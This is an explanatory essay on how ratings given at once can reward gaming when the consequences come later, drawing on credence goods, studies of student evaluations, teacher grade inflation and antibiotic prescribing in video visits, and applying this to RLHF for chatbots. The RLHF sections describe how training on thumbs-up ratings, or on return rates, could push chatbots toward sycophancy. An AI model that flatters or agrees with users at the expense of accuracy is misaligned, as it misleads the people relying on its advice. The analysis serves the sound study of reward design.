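# Immediate ratings and delayed consequences in human professions and AI training

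## What a rating given at once can and cannot measure

An immediate rating is a score that someone gives at the end of an interaction, before anyone knows its consequences. Many service jobs use these ratings, as does much of the training of AI chatbots. Patients fill in satisfaction surveys, students evaluate their teachers at the end of term, car owners review the garage, and chatbot users click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

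A patient gives her doctor's visit top marks because the doctor was kind and unhurried. A week later she falls seriously ill with something the doctor missed. A man asks a chatbot whether he can break his lease without a penalty. The answer is clear and friendly, so he clicks thumbs-up, gives notice and loses his deposit. Both ratings were sincere, but both were wrong about what mattered most. The patient can go back and complain, change doctors or sue, and if she ends up in hospital, her records will include the earlier visit. The man, though, may never reopen the conversation, and his thumbs-up for the bad answer stays in the company's data.

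The illness and the lost deposit are late signals, meaning evidence about the quality of a service that appears only after the interaction. Other late signals include hospital readmissions, later exam results, lawsuits and whether a customer returns. The patient may also have a repeated relationship with her doctor, meaning a series of dealings in which each can react to how the other behaved before. Late signals and repeated relationships matter because of gaming, which is raising a measured score in ways that don't improve, or that harm, what the score should track. A doctor games a satisfaction survey by leaving out an unwelcome warning to keep the patient cheerful, but not by learning to explain things better.

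An immediate rating is good evidence about what the rater has already experienced, such as whether an explanation made sense, the tone suited the occasion, or a receptionist was rude. Raters can also try to predict consequences. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of answers to people seeking advice online, raters ranked four answers by overall effectiveness, then ranked them again while imagining that the person followed the advice for the next few months. The second ranking is still a forecast, and the advice itself can distort it. Because of this risk, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* that raters instead give a hindsight rating, after seeing a real or simulated outcome.

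### Services the buyer cannot judge

Waiting does not always let a buyer judge a service. Economists use the term credence goods for services, including car repairs and much of medicine, whose quality or necessity the buyer often cannot judge even after receiving them. A car owner can see that a fault has gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or only an adjustment. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) starts with the common advice to ask a mechanic for any part he replaces. The owner can then confirm that the part was replaced, and may be able to see whether it was broken. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck et al.) notes that the term also covers goods such as organic food, where buyers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it. A chatbot's user may be unable to tell either what answer they needed or whether they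 got it.

An expert can exploit a customer's ignorance by doing too little to fix the problem (undertreatment), doing more than it needs (overtreatment), or billing for work never done (overcharging). Which of these is profitable depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage whose customer cannot observe the repair but pays only if the car runs afterwards. A dishonest garage will do a small repair and bill for a large one. If the customer asks for the old parts, the garage can no longer bill for parts it didn't replace, but it has a reason to replace parts unnecessarily.

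Late signals therefore reveal some kinds of bad work much better than others. Undertreatment tends to be discovered because the fault comes back. After overtreatment, the owner has a working car and a good opinion of the mechanic, and still has both a month later. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Fifty of them recommended treatment anyway. Had he accepted, he would probably have had sound teeth and no complaint. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite another Swiss finding that suggests overtreatment, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is weaker evidence, since doctors' families may differ in health and in their willingness to have surgery.

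People ask chatbots many questions whose answers they can't check when they give a rating. Someone who asks about a lease, for example, probably wouldn't have needed to ask if they could check the answer.

### Where the rating falls in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce responses that people, or a model predicting people's judgements, rate highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by a researcher who has trained many open models this way, sets out the usual recipe. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. Then:

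1. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A person says which is better, often on a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response instead.
3. Developers use these judgements to fit a reward model, a second network that takes in any response and puts out a number estimating how well people would like it.
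4. The first model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 in the last step.

The human judgement enters at step 2, when the person has read the response and nothing else has happened. The rest of the loop extrapolates from it. In symbols, training searches for the model π that makes the following as large as possible:

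E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward, which is the reward model's score. Training pushes a model to increase this score. E means the average over many prompts and responses. The second term is a penalty of strength β for drifting too far from the starting model π_ref. The formula has no term for what the user did after reading y.

A reward's horizon is how far past a response it counts outcomes, and in standard RLHF it is zero. As Lambert explains, each episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. Textbook reinforcement learning instead adds up rewards over many steps and uses a discount factor to shrink the later ones. RLHF code usually sets that factor to 1, so later rewards are not shrunk, but the steps are only the successive pieces of text within a single response. When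 raters see whole conversations, they usually judge only the final turn, and even ratings of every turn leave out what happens after the conversation ends.

RLHF is now only one part of how developers train chatbots. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the known one and award 1 or 0. For code, it can run unit tests, which check the output of the model's program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Developers also use AI judges to compare responses against written principles or a checklist for the particular prompt, partly because they are cheaper than human judges. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's reward signals are based on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with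 the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

A unit test also gives an immediate result, but flattery can't make a broken program pass. The contrast with doctors and mechanics therefore applies to the part of training that depends on approval. That part matters most where no test exists, as with a family quarrel or a worrying symptom. AI judges fall between unit tests and user ratings. They can apply a principle that a flattered user would forget, but they also rate only the text of a response, not its consequences.

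### When honesty pays

At the end of a visit, a doctor's patient cannot see the consequences either. But the doctor may see the patient again, while a single scored response has no next visit. A small model shows how much difference the prospect of another visit can make.

Suppose a provider earns m from each honest visit and can gain an extra g, once, by gaming. If the provider games, the client finds out and leaves with probability d. Money from the next visit counts for δ times as much as money today, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next visit anyway. An honest provider with a loyal client can look forward, after today, to

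δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δ·m / (1 − δ)

Gaming brings in g now and puts that whole sum at risk with probability d. Honesty therefore pays when

g ≤ δ·d·m / (1 − δ)

A provider who plans to game at every visit, and not just once, faces exactly the same threshold.

With m = 100 and δ = 0.9, the future of the relationship is worth 900. If gaming drives the client away only one time in twenty (d = 0.05), the limit is 45, and a provider who could make 50 by gaming has a reason to do it. If it drives the client away half the time, the limit rises to 450. With a one-off client, δ and the limit are both zero, so any gain is a reason to game. Plenty of doctors are still honest with patients they will never see again, but the formula leaves out conscience, professional standards and the law. The evidence on how well the incentive works on real mechanics with repeat customers is mixed.

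The reasoning goes back to Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), which examines when firms keep promises that no court enforces. It assumes the best case for detection, in which buyers talk to one another freely and a firm that cheats one customer loses them all. In the terms used here, d is 1, and the loss extends beyond a single client. Even then, if competition has driven the price down to cost, the firm cheats, because it has no profit on future sales to lose. Keeping firms honest requires a price premium, and a larger one if news travels badly, buyers forget, or new customers who don't know the firm's record keep arriving. So m has to measure what the provider would actually lose, which may be almost nothing when one patient leaves a doctor with a long waiting list.

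The formula also assumes that honest work never drives anyone away, which is too kind to clients. Let h be the probability that a client leaves after an honest visit. The condition becomes

g ≤ δ·(d − h)·m / (1 − δ·(1 − h))

When gaming makes clients more likely to return, d is smaller than h and the right-hand side is negative. For example, if one patient in ten leaves after hearing an unwelcome truth and one in twenty after hearing a comfortable falsehood, the limit is about −24, with m and δ as before. Repeat business then rewards deception instead of protecting the client, and the provider would do better by gaming even if each act of gaming lowered the immediate payoff by 20.

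Standard RLHF matches the one-off case, δ = 0. Training makes whatever raises the score more frequent, and no later loss counts against it, so this matters even if the model never considers whether users will return. The company that runs the model may change the next version when customers leave, but that is a decision its staff make about a later product, far removed from the response that did the damage. A developer could account for later consequences by rewarding the return rate, the share of users who come back within a set time such as a day or a week. Whether that helps depends on the sign of d − h. If users come back more often to a model that flatters or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or their interests (sycophancy), then rewarding returns pushes training in the same direction as the thumbs-up.

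### Four questions about a late signal

Doctors, teachers, mechanics and chatbots differ in almost every term of this model. The differences that matter are whether the late signal reaches the one who acted, how soon it arrives, whether anything depends on it, and whether it favours honest work.

Feedback from a later outcome can reach the right person only through attribution, which means tracing the outcome to the person, decision or response that caused it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a car that runs well when the owner collects it but shows the old symptoms a few weeks later. A longer guarantee would cover that failure, but it would also cover faults unrelated to the repair and might lead the owner to take less care of the car. Attribution is harder still in medicine, because good treatment sometimes fails by chance. A chatbot user who loses a deposit may also have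 consulted a friend and two websites, and the model that gave the advice may no longer be in service.

Delay weakens a signal even when it reaches its target. In the example with d = 0.5, a single act of gaming had to bring in more than 450 to be worthwhile, assuming the client would leave before the next visit. If the bad result takes ten visits to show, the same loss comes later, so the threshold falls to about 174. A dishonest provider also has nine more visits in which to keep gaming.

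Feedback can reach the right person promptly and still change nothing if nobody's income, licence or reputation depends on it. The equivalent for a model in training is a complaint that the company records but never turns into a reward.

Economists have built models of "bad reputation" in which honesty is not rewarded over time. People tend to assume that it is, which makes the last question the easiest to overlook. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer illustrate these models with a mechanic whose last two customers both happened to need new engines. The third needs one too, but the mechanic may not replace it for fear of becoming known as someone who always replaces the engine. When Grosskopf and Sarin looked for this effect in laboratory experiments in 2010, they found hardly any sign of it, though the benefits of reputation were also weaker than theory had predicted.

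## Calculus at the US Air Force Academy: student ratings and follow-on courses

Many universities use students' end-of-term ratings of their professors when deciding whom to hire and promote. Students' results in later courses could also indicate teaching quality, because those who learned their first-year calculus properly should do better in courses that use it. But few universities can learn much from those results. In *Student Teaching Evaluations are Effective, but Not in the Way You Think*, the mathematician Devlin draws on twelve years as a department chair and dean. He points out that students drop out, choose different electives and change their majors, so a professor's former students never sit a common set of later exams. Students often choose their professors as well. If the keenest ones all pick the same professor, that professor's classes will do well for years whatever the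 teaching is like.

At the US Air Force Academy, a four-year military college in Colorado, students cannot choose who teaches their compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The registrar placed students in sections of about 20, at random with respect to academic ability. Everyone teaching introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam in the same testing period. One professor marked question 1 for every student on the course, another marked question 2, and so on. Professors set no quizzes or assignments of their own, so a lenient professor had almost no way to raise students' marks except through their teaching.

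After calculus, all students had to take the courses that depended on it and sit the exams, whatever their major or the quality of their calculus professor. These courses included Calculus II, statistics, physics and several kinds of engineering. The registrar again assigned their professors. To check that the assignment was random, Carrell and West drew 10,000 simulated sections for each real one and compared the students' earlier academic records. There were signs of non-random assignment in 1 of 80 comparisons under one statistical test and 3 of 80 under another, when chance alone would produce about 4.

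### Two scores for each professor

Economists use the term value added for the difference a teacher makes to students' results after allowing for the students' own backgrounds. Carrell and West estimated it twice for each calculus professor. Current-course value added is the professor's effect on marks in calculus itself. Later-course value added is the same professor's effect on the same students' marks in the courses that required calculus. Stripped down, the model is:

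calculus mark = background + professor's current-course effect + luck of the section + everything else

later mark = background + calculus professor's later-course effect + luck of the section + everything else

"Luck of the section" means anything that raises or lowers a whole class's performance, such as an unusually studious group of friends. Carrell and West could separate it from the professor's effect because professors taught an average of nearly seven sections each.

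Calculus professors affected students' marks in later courses about as much as in their own. In each case, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures spread; about two-thirds of students usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.) In calculus, that was about 0.6 per cent of the points a student earned. The effect on each student is small, but it applies to every class the professor teaches.

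Professors with higher value added in the current course tended to have lower value added in later courses. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.68, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Student ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with current-course value added and −0.31 with later-course value added. The professor who ranked last on later-course value added ranked sixth on student ratings and seventh on current-course value added.

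Students were no better at judging their professors when the form asked directly about learning. Professors who scored one point higher on "amount you learned in the course" had value added in later courses that was about half a standard deviation lower. Students have little to compare their understanding with until they need to use it, which is a reason to look at exam results after AI tutoring as well as students' ratings of the tutor.

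Professors with more than three years' teaching experience also scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than newer colleagues on current-course value added, but 0.66 higher on later-course value added. A department that promoted people on their calculus results would have tended to pass over the professors who prepared students best for engineering.

### How firm the reversal is

The −0.68 correlation is less certain than it looks. Carrell and West also directly estimate the covariance between the two kinds of value added. It is −0.0004, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043, so the data are compatible with no relationship or even a positive one. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two measures' standard deviations gives a correlation of only about −0.15. The −0.68 comes from ranking professors by single best estimates of their value added, which ignores how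 uncertain those estimates are.

They were very uncertain. In the later courses, chance differences between sections had a variance of about 0.025, ten times the variance due to the professor. On these figures, even after averaging over seven sections, at most about 40 per cent of the differences between professors' later averages would reflect the professors themselves, so the professor who came last may not have been the worst.

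The safest conclusion is that a professor's calculus results did not predict how students would do afterwards. The evidence that students of higher-rated professors did worse in later courses is somewhat stronger. All six rating questions that Carrell and West report were negatively related to later-course value added, three of them significantly at the 5 per cent level and three at the 10 per cent level. But the same students answered all six questions, so these are not six independent confirmations.

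Carrell and West acknowledge that they can only conjecture why the reversal happened. Every professor had a copy of the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it covered while others taught the subject more broadly. Students who found calculus easy under a professor who taught to the exam may then have studied too little the next year. Alternatively, students who got disappointing calculus marks may have worked harder afterwards to compensate. In that case, some professors' students did better later because they had been taught badly, and judging professors by later results would reward the wrong people.

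No one varied how much the ratings counted, so the study can't show whether professors changed their teaching to win better ratings. Ratings could mislead even if no professor tried to game them.

### Bocconi and the University of Phoenix

The Academy is unusual, but Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found much the same at Bocconi, a private university in Milan. They studied 1,206 students who entered in 1998, when the university randomly assigned students to classes for each compulsory course. They measured a teacher's effectiveness by how well students did in their other compulsory courses from that term onwards. A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective received an overall rating about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well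 in the teacher's own exam got higher ratings.

Braga and colleagues also tested the idea that students make up for bad teaching with later effort. They recalculated effectiveness after allowing for each student's earlier grades, and the scores changed little. They favour a different explanation, in which good teaching is hard work for the student. Suppose a teacher spends a share μ of the course on real teaching and the rest on coaching for the exam. A student who puts in effort e gets

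grade = μ·f(e) + (1 − μ)·c

where f(e) is what effort earns under real teaching and c is the grade that coaching gives anyone. The student cares about the grade but dislikes effort, and more so the less able they are:

satisfaction = grade − e² / (2a)

where a is ability. Once the student has chosen the best level of effort, e*, a little more real teaching changes satisfaction in proportion to f(e*) − c. This is positive for able students, who work hard enough to beat the coached grade, and negative for the rest. A class with many weaker students can therefore mark down a teacher who would have taught them more.

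If this is right, the conflict between ratings and later results should be weaker in classes with a larger share of able students. In the quarter of classes with the largest share of high scorers on the entrance test, it was about a quarter as strong as in the whole sample. Ratings were also lower on cold and rainy days, even though students filled in the forms before the lecture and were supposed to judge the whole course. So ratings partly reflect how students feel at the time, although the weather effect doesn't show that they resent hard work.

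Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007), in *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction*, found that ratings rose with current grades. Among students with similar current grades, ratings were unrelated to learning as measured by later grades, which Weinberg and colleagues attribute partly to students not knowing how much they had learned. The Academy and Bocconi studies instead found a negative relationship between ratings and later performance.

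The main evidence against a general trade-off between students' immediate and later performance comes from the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university in the United States. In *Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education*, De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange (2019) analysed 339,844 students taking an algebra course there. Instructors whose students did well in algebra also tended to have students who did well in the next maths course. The correlation was 0.60 after adjusting for chance differences between sections, and almost the same when they used final exam scores instead of grades.

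This agreement was strongest in face-to-face classes, where the correlation was 0.66. The comparison was also least reliable there, because assignment was not random and many students had the same instructor for both courses. In online classes, where assignment was close to random, the correlation was only 0.17, and instructors barely differed in their effect on the next course.

Even at Phoenix, student ratings had little relationship with later results, and only 37 per cent of students gave a rating. Hoffmann and Oreopoulos's 2009 study at a large Canadian university, which De Vlieger and colleagues cite, comes closest to supporting ratings. It found that ratings predicted students' academic performance much better than a professor's rank or other formal characteristics did. But students there could choose their professors, so some highly rated professors may have attracted better students.

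### Lenient grading in Los Angeles and Maryland

Because teachers at the Academy shared the marking, they could not easily please students by giving them higher grades. Teachers elsewhere have more freedom to do this. Braga and colleagues cite several studies in which teachers who gave higher grades for the same learning received better ratings. They also report an anecdote from Bocconi's statistics course, where teachers usually marked each other's classes. In the one year they did not, average grades rose substantially.

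Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, studied the later outcomes of high-school students with lenient teachers. They used records from Los Angeles (2004 to 2013) and Maryland (2013 to 2023), and the Maryland records were linked to college attendance and earnings. The study has no student ratings of teachers, so it shows that leniency later harmed students but not whether teachers benefited from it.

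Denning and colleagues measured leniency by comparing each student's grade with a prediction based on that year's standardised test score, earlier grades and test scores, attendance and other background. They called the amount by which a teacher's students regularly exceeded their predicted grades "mean grade inflation". For a separate measure, "passing grade inflation", they predicted whether each student would pass. A teacher who turns Bs into As scores high on the first measure, and one who turns Fs into Ds may score high on both.

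The students did worse later, which is evidence against the possibility that high grades also reward something real that tests miss, such as working well in a group. These students were not randomly assigned, so the results depend on the background information being good enough. Denning and colleagues checked for bias using students' records from two years earlier, which they had left out of the prediction, and found almost no sign of it. Differences that no record captures could still affect the results.

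The table gives the effect of one year with maths and English teachers whose combined inflation was one standard deviation above average, holding the other kind of inflation constant.

| Later outcome | Mean grade inflation | Passing grade inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's maths score, Los Angeles | 0.024 standard deviations lower | No effect |
| Next year's English score, Los Angeles | 0.021 standard deviations lower | No effect |
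| Graduating within five years, Los Angeles | 0.8 percentage points less likely | 0.5 percentage points more likely |
| Graduating within five years, Maryland | 0.1 percentage points less likely | 0.2 percentage points more likely |
| Enrolling in a two-year degree, Maryland | Less likely | More likely |
| Enrolling in a four-year degree, Maryland | Less likely | Less likely |
| Earnings in the six years after high school, Maryland | About $56 to $145 a year lower | Slightly higher for three years, then no clear effect |

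The loss in maths scores was about a fifth as large as the gain from having teachers one standard deviation better at raising test scores. The loss was smaller in Maryland, where students sat fewer standardised tests.

Denning and colleagues also estimated that one year with a teacher whose mean grade inflation is one standard deviation higher costs that teacher's students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings, or about $2,300 each. They multiplied the roughly 0.9 per cent shortfall in earnings over the first six years after high school by 92 students and by $522,000, an earlier estimate of the present value of lifetime earnings. They then halved the result because each student had two teachers in the calculation. Most of the loss is projected, since the calculation assumes that the gap seen in the first six years lasts for a whole career.

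Passing borderline students had more mixed effects. It kept some from repeating a year and helped some graduate, though the graduation effect in Los Angeles was only weakly significant. It also made students less likely to complete a four-year degree. The two kinds of leniency were hard to separate in Los Angeles, where their correlation was 0.86, so the estimates there depend on the minority of teachers who practised one much more than the other.

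These results complicate correcting an immediate score with a late signal, because late signals can conflict. A school that judged teachers by graduation rates would encourage them to pass borderline students. A school that looked at the next year's test scores would see no benefit from passing those students, and one that followed them to the end of college might discourage it.

### What the later results cost the teachers

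Carrell and West don't describe any promotion, pay rise or reprimand at the Academy that depended on how calculus students did in later courses. They calculated the later-course scores themselves, from years of records. A professor could hardly have noticed the effect alone, since it was small and spread over courses that other people taught. Students couldn't go elsewhere either, because they had to take the later courses and couldn't choose their professors. Under the formula for when honesty is advantageous, a professor who sacrificed later learning for better ratings would have lost nothing by it.

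Phoenix had less excuse than the Academy for overlooking instructors' effects on the next course. The gap in those effects between good and average instructors was about four times as large as at the Academy, and instructors taught about a dozen sections of the algebra course on average, which should make the differences easier to measure. Yet De Vlieger and colleagues report that the university judged instructors mainly by student ratings and paid them mostly by length of service. It also investigated instructors whose grades looked too high, which can catch lenient grading but doesn't measure how students do in the next course.

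Denning and colleagues likewise report no penalty for teachers whose former students did badly. They note that some schools may press teachers not to fail anyone, which would directly reward passing-grade inflation. In all these places, researchers could measure students' later results, but those results did nothing to curb gaming because no teacher's pay or position depended on them.

None of this shows that attaching consequences to students' later performance would have worked. Luck affected the Academy's results so much that a bonus for later performance would often go to the wrong professor, and it would arrive a year or more after the teaching. Braga and colleagues suggest the simpler change of collecting ratings later, once students have had a chance to use what they learned. These would be hindsight ratings rather than immediate ones. They caution that by then students may have forgotten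 the course, or may use the form to take revenge for a low grade.

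## Antibiotics for colds: one-off video visits and the regular doctor

Unlike the Air Force Academy cadets, who could not leave their calculus professors, patients can change doctors, though many see the same one for years. Someone with a cold can go to that regular doctor or use an app for a video visit with a doctor they will probably never see again, which they can rate as soon as it ends. If expecting to see a patient again keeps doctors honest, the regular doctor should be less willing than the video doctor to prescribe antibiotics that won't help.

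Colds make a good test because many patients want antibiotics, which usually don't help. Viruses cause most colds, coughs and sore throats, and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Kathleen Li, an emergency physician at the University of Michigan, says more than 90 per cent of patients who see a doctor about an acute cough have a viral illness, according to Fromson's *Hospital-affiliated doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics through telehealth than third-party physicians*. The harms of antibiotics come later or fall on other people. The drugs can cause stomach trouble and allergic reactions, and overuse breeds bacteria that they no longer kill.

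As with other overtreatment, a patient who gets a needless antibiotic is unlikely to find out, because the cold clears up anyway. *Effects of antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infection on future consultations* (Adamu, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) cites trials in which patients randomly assigned to antibiotics came away believing more strongly that antibiotics work. A resistant infection years later is also almost impossible to trace to one doctor's prescription. A continuing relationship with a doctor therefore can't curb this kind of overtreatment by exposing it, and would have to work in some other way, such as by making patients more willing to accept a refusal.

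Doctors respond to what they think patients want, which may differ from what patients actually want. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of people with acute coughs in several countries, patients who hoped for antibiotics had about 2.5 times the odds of getting them. When clinicians thought a patient wanted antibiotics, the odds were twelve times as high. Patients who didn't get antibiotics were less satisfied only if they had hoped for them.

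### Ratings after video visits

Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic published the best-known study of ratings and antibiotics in 2018. They examined 8,437 visits by adults to an online medical service between 2013 and 2016, according to Advisory Board's *Give me antibiotics—or else* (2018). The service had 85 doctors, according to Healthcare Dive. Charles Foster and others at the Cleveland Clinic later studied children, whose parents gave the ratings. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* describes the results.

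Neither study involved a programme to limit antibiotics. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues studied Included Health, a company that had one, in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (2024). The company trained its doctors in when to use antibiotics and showed them role-played conversations about refusing to prescribe them. Its doctors handled 68,607 visits for colds and bronchitis in a year, and patients rated 47,695 of those visits.

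| Study | Visits with an antibiotic | Five stars after an antibiotic | Five stars after another drug | Five stars after no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues, adults | 66% | 91% | 86% | 72% |
| Foster and colleagues, children | 55% | 93% | 89% | 81% |
| Kambam and colleagues, adults | 15% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

The prescribing rates are not directly comparable, because Kambam and colleagues counted only diagnoses that never call for antibiotics, while the other two studies included sinusitis and sore throats, which sometimes do. But Included Health's doctors prescribed antibiotics almost 75 per cent less often for colds and 50 per cent less often for bronchitis than doctors at other online services, according to published rates. Relabelling could explain some of the difference, since a doctor who wanted to prescribe could record a cold as sinusitis, and the visit would drop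 out of the study.

Even with the training, patients gave better ratings when they were prescribed antibiotics. The odds of five stars (five-star ratings divided by lower ones) were 2.56 times as high after an antibiotic as after no prescription, adjusting for the diagnosis, the length of the visit and other differences. The gap in average ratings was small because nearly everyone gave five stars. Before these adjustments, visits averaged 4.97 stars when the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, 4.93 when the doctor prescribed something else, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray, and 4.83 when the doctor prescribed nothing. If the prescriptions caused these differences, prescribing something other than an antibiotic would recover 0.10 of the 0.14 stars a doctor loses by prescribing nothing.

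Kambam and colleagues doubt whether such small differences mean much, but the differences might matter to a doctor whose employer ranks staff by rating. Martinez and colleagues note that companies usually judge doctors by percentile, and that patients may distinguish between a doctor with 4.7 stars and one with 4.9. Bad ratings were also concentrated among patients who were prescribed nothing, who accounted for 23 per cent of the rated visits at Included Health but two-thirds of the one-star ratings.

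Doctors have other reasons to prescribe, including saving time. Martinez told Advisory Board that writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one, and in a related study the saving was 20 seconds a visit. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of one online service in which the quarter of doctors who prescribed least gave antibiotics to 40 per cent of patients with respiratory complaints, and the quarter who prescribed most gave them to 87 per cent. These doctors all shared a rating system, so it can't account for a spread that wide unless some cared about their ratings far more than others.

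In Foster's study, paediatricians' odds of prescribing antibiotics were less than half those of other doctors, yet their odds of getting five stars were 1.5 times as high. Longer visits improved the ratings only when the doctor prescribed no antibiotic, which suggests that parents valued an explanation. So a doctor can refuse antibiotics and still please people, but doing so takes time and skill.

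### Family practices and video companies

The gap between one-off and continuing care is clearest among children. Kristin Ray and colleagues (2019) used an American health plan's records to compare children's visits to a video company, to urgent care centres (walk-in clinics for minor emergencies) and to primary care practices. They matched visits by age, state, diagnosis and other factors, according to UPMC Children's Hospital. The video doctors prescribed antibiotics in 52 per cent of visits for respiratory infections, the urgent care centres in 42 per cent and the primary care practices in 31 per cent. The samples included 4,604 video visits and 485,201 primary care visits, according to JUCM's *Telemedicine ‘Visits’ Are More Likely to Result in Guideline-Noncompliant Antibiotic Prescriptions*.

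These settings differ in more than the relationship between doctor and patient. A video doctor can't look into an ear or swab a throat. Eli Sprecher and Jonathan Finkelstein, in a commentary quoted by CIDRAP, suggest that video visits might be safer with a practice that knows the family, has the child's records, can make appointments and can step in if the symptoms change. A practice could have the records and offer appointments without knowing the family.

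*Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) removed one of the differences by comparing only video visits. The study matched 14,202 children's visits with primary care practices to 14,627 with video-only companies, all in 2022, by age, sex, chronic illness and where the child lived. The practices prescribed antibiotics in 28.9 per cent of visits and the companies in 37.2 per cent. Video itself does not seem to cause overprescribing. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* (2026) covered 694 American clinics, where doctors prescribed antibiotics in 34.6 per cent of video visits and 46.8 per cent of in-person visits, though sicker children may have been more likely to be seen in person.

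Almost all of the 8.3-point gap that Wittman and colleagues found came from differences in diagnosis. The companies' doctors diagnosed a condition that might call for antibiotics, such as sinusitis or an ear infection, in 28.4 per cent of visits, against 19.0 per cent at the practices. After such a diagnosis, doctors in both settings prescribed an antibiotic about 80 per cent of the time. Prescriptions for illnesses that never call for antibiotics account for 0.9 points of the gap.

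The companies may have seen more children with bacterial infections, because parents who suspected one chose the quickest appointment, or their doctors may have recorded more bacterial infections to justify prescriptions that parents wanted. Billing records can't show which explanation is right, since they contain the diagnosis but not the evidence for it. When Wittman and colleagues also matched visits by diagnosis, the practices still prescribed antibiotics less often than the companies did.

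Training could also explain part of the gap. In the primary care practices, paediatricians departed from the guidelines in 13.6 per cent of visits and family doctors in 25.4 per cent. The records did not give the specialties of the companies' doctors. The study also did not establish whether a child had ever met the doctor who saw them by video. It classed a provider as primary care if less than half of its visits were by video, and a "provider" could be a whole clinic.

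Antibiotic prescribing rates can differ widely even when no patient is seeing their regular doctor. Li and colleagues studied an on-demand video service for employees of a large academic health system. The system's own emergency physicians handled some visits and an outside contractor's doctors handled others. The contractor's doctors prescribed antibiotics in 37 per cent of visits for respiratory infections, compared with 18 per cent for the emergency physicians. After adjustment, the gap was still about 15 percentage points, though that figure is rough because it is based on only about 250 visits. mHealthIntelligence's *Vendor-Affiliated Telehealth Providers Prescribe Antibiotics More Often* lists the adjustment factors as the patient's age and whether the visit was on a weekend or overnight. Li suggested to Fromson that the contractor's doctors may have prescribed antibiotics as a precaution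 because they could not see patients' records.

The evidence that regular doctors prescribe better is weaker for adults. *Antibiotic prescription rates similar, often inappropriate, for telemedicine and office visits* (I.M. Matters, 2015) reports on a comparison that found similar antibiotic rates at Teladoc, a video company, and in doctors' offices, with a lot of inappropriate prescribing in both. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies of adults found smaller differences than theirs or none, according to The Hospitalist's *DTC telemedicine*.

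In face-to-face care, inappropriate prescribing does not closely track the length of the relationship either. Healthcare Dive cites a study of patients with bronchitis, flu or asthma in which urgent care centres wrongly gave antibiotics to 46 per cent, medical offices to 17 per cent and retail clinics to 14 per cent. Retail clinics, which operate inside shops and pharmacies, mostly treat people who drop in, so they should have had among the highest rates if a continuing relationship were the main restraint.

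### Regular doctors with patients to lose

A regular doctor who refuses an antibiotic risks more future business than a video doctor does. Lam, Wun and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in antibiotic use between patients with and without a regular doctor*, surveyed 2,471 adults in Hong Kong by telephone. Of those with a regular doctor, 17.4 per cent said they had taken antibiotics for their last cold or similar infection, against 10.1 per cent of those without. The researchers had expected people with a regular doctor to use fewer. After adjustment for age, sex, education, income and use of private or public care, people with a regular doctor had 1.76 times the odds of having taken antibiotics. The two groups were about equally likely to have asked for antibiotics or to have expected them.

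In Hong Kong, private doctors earn a fee for each visit and patients can switch freely. Lam and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that doctors may prescribe antibiotics because they fear losing dissatisfied patients. The survey relied on memory and did not ask about health, so people with a regular doctor may simply have been sicker. They were also more likely to say they always finished a course of antibiotics, which may reflect a benefit of the relationship.

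Doctors often say that knowing a patient helps them refuse antibiotics. Lam and colleagues cite interviews in which doctors said it was easier to refuse long-standing patients than new ones. In *Exploring antibiotic prescribing in public and private primary care settings in Singapore*, doctors described trust as central to explaining why a patient did not need antibiotics. They also admitted giving antibiotics to insistent patients when they had no time to explain, and one doctor sometimes saw 80 or 90 patients in a day.

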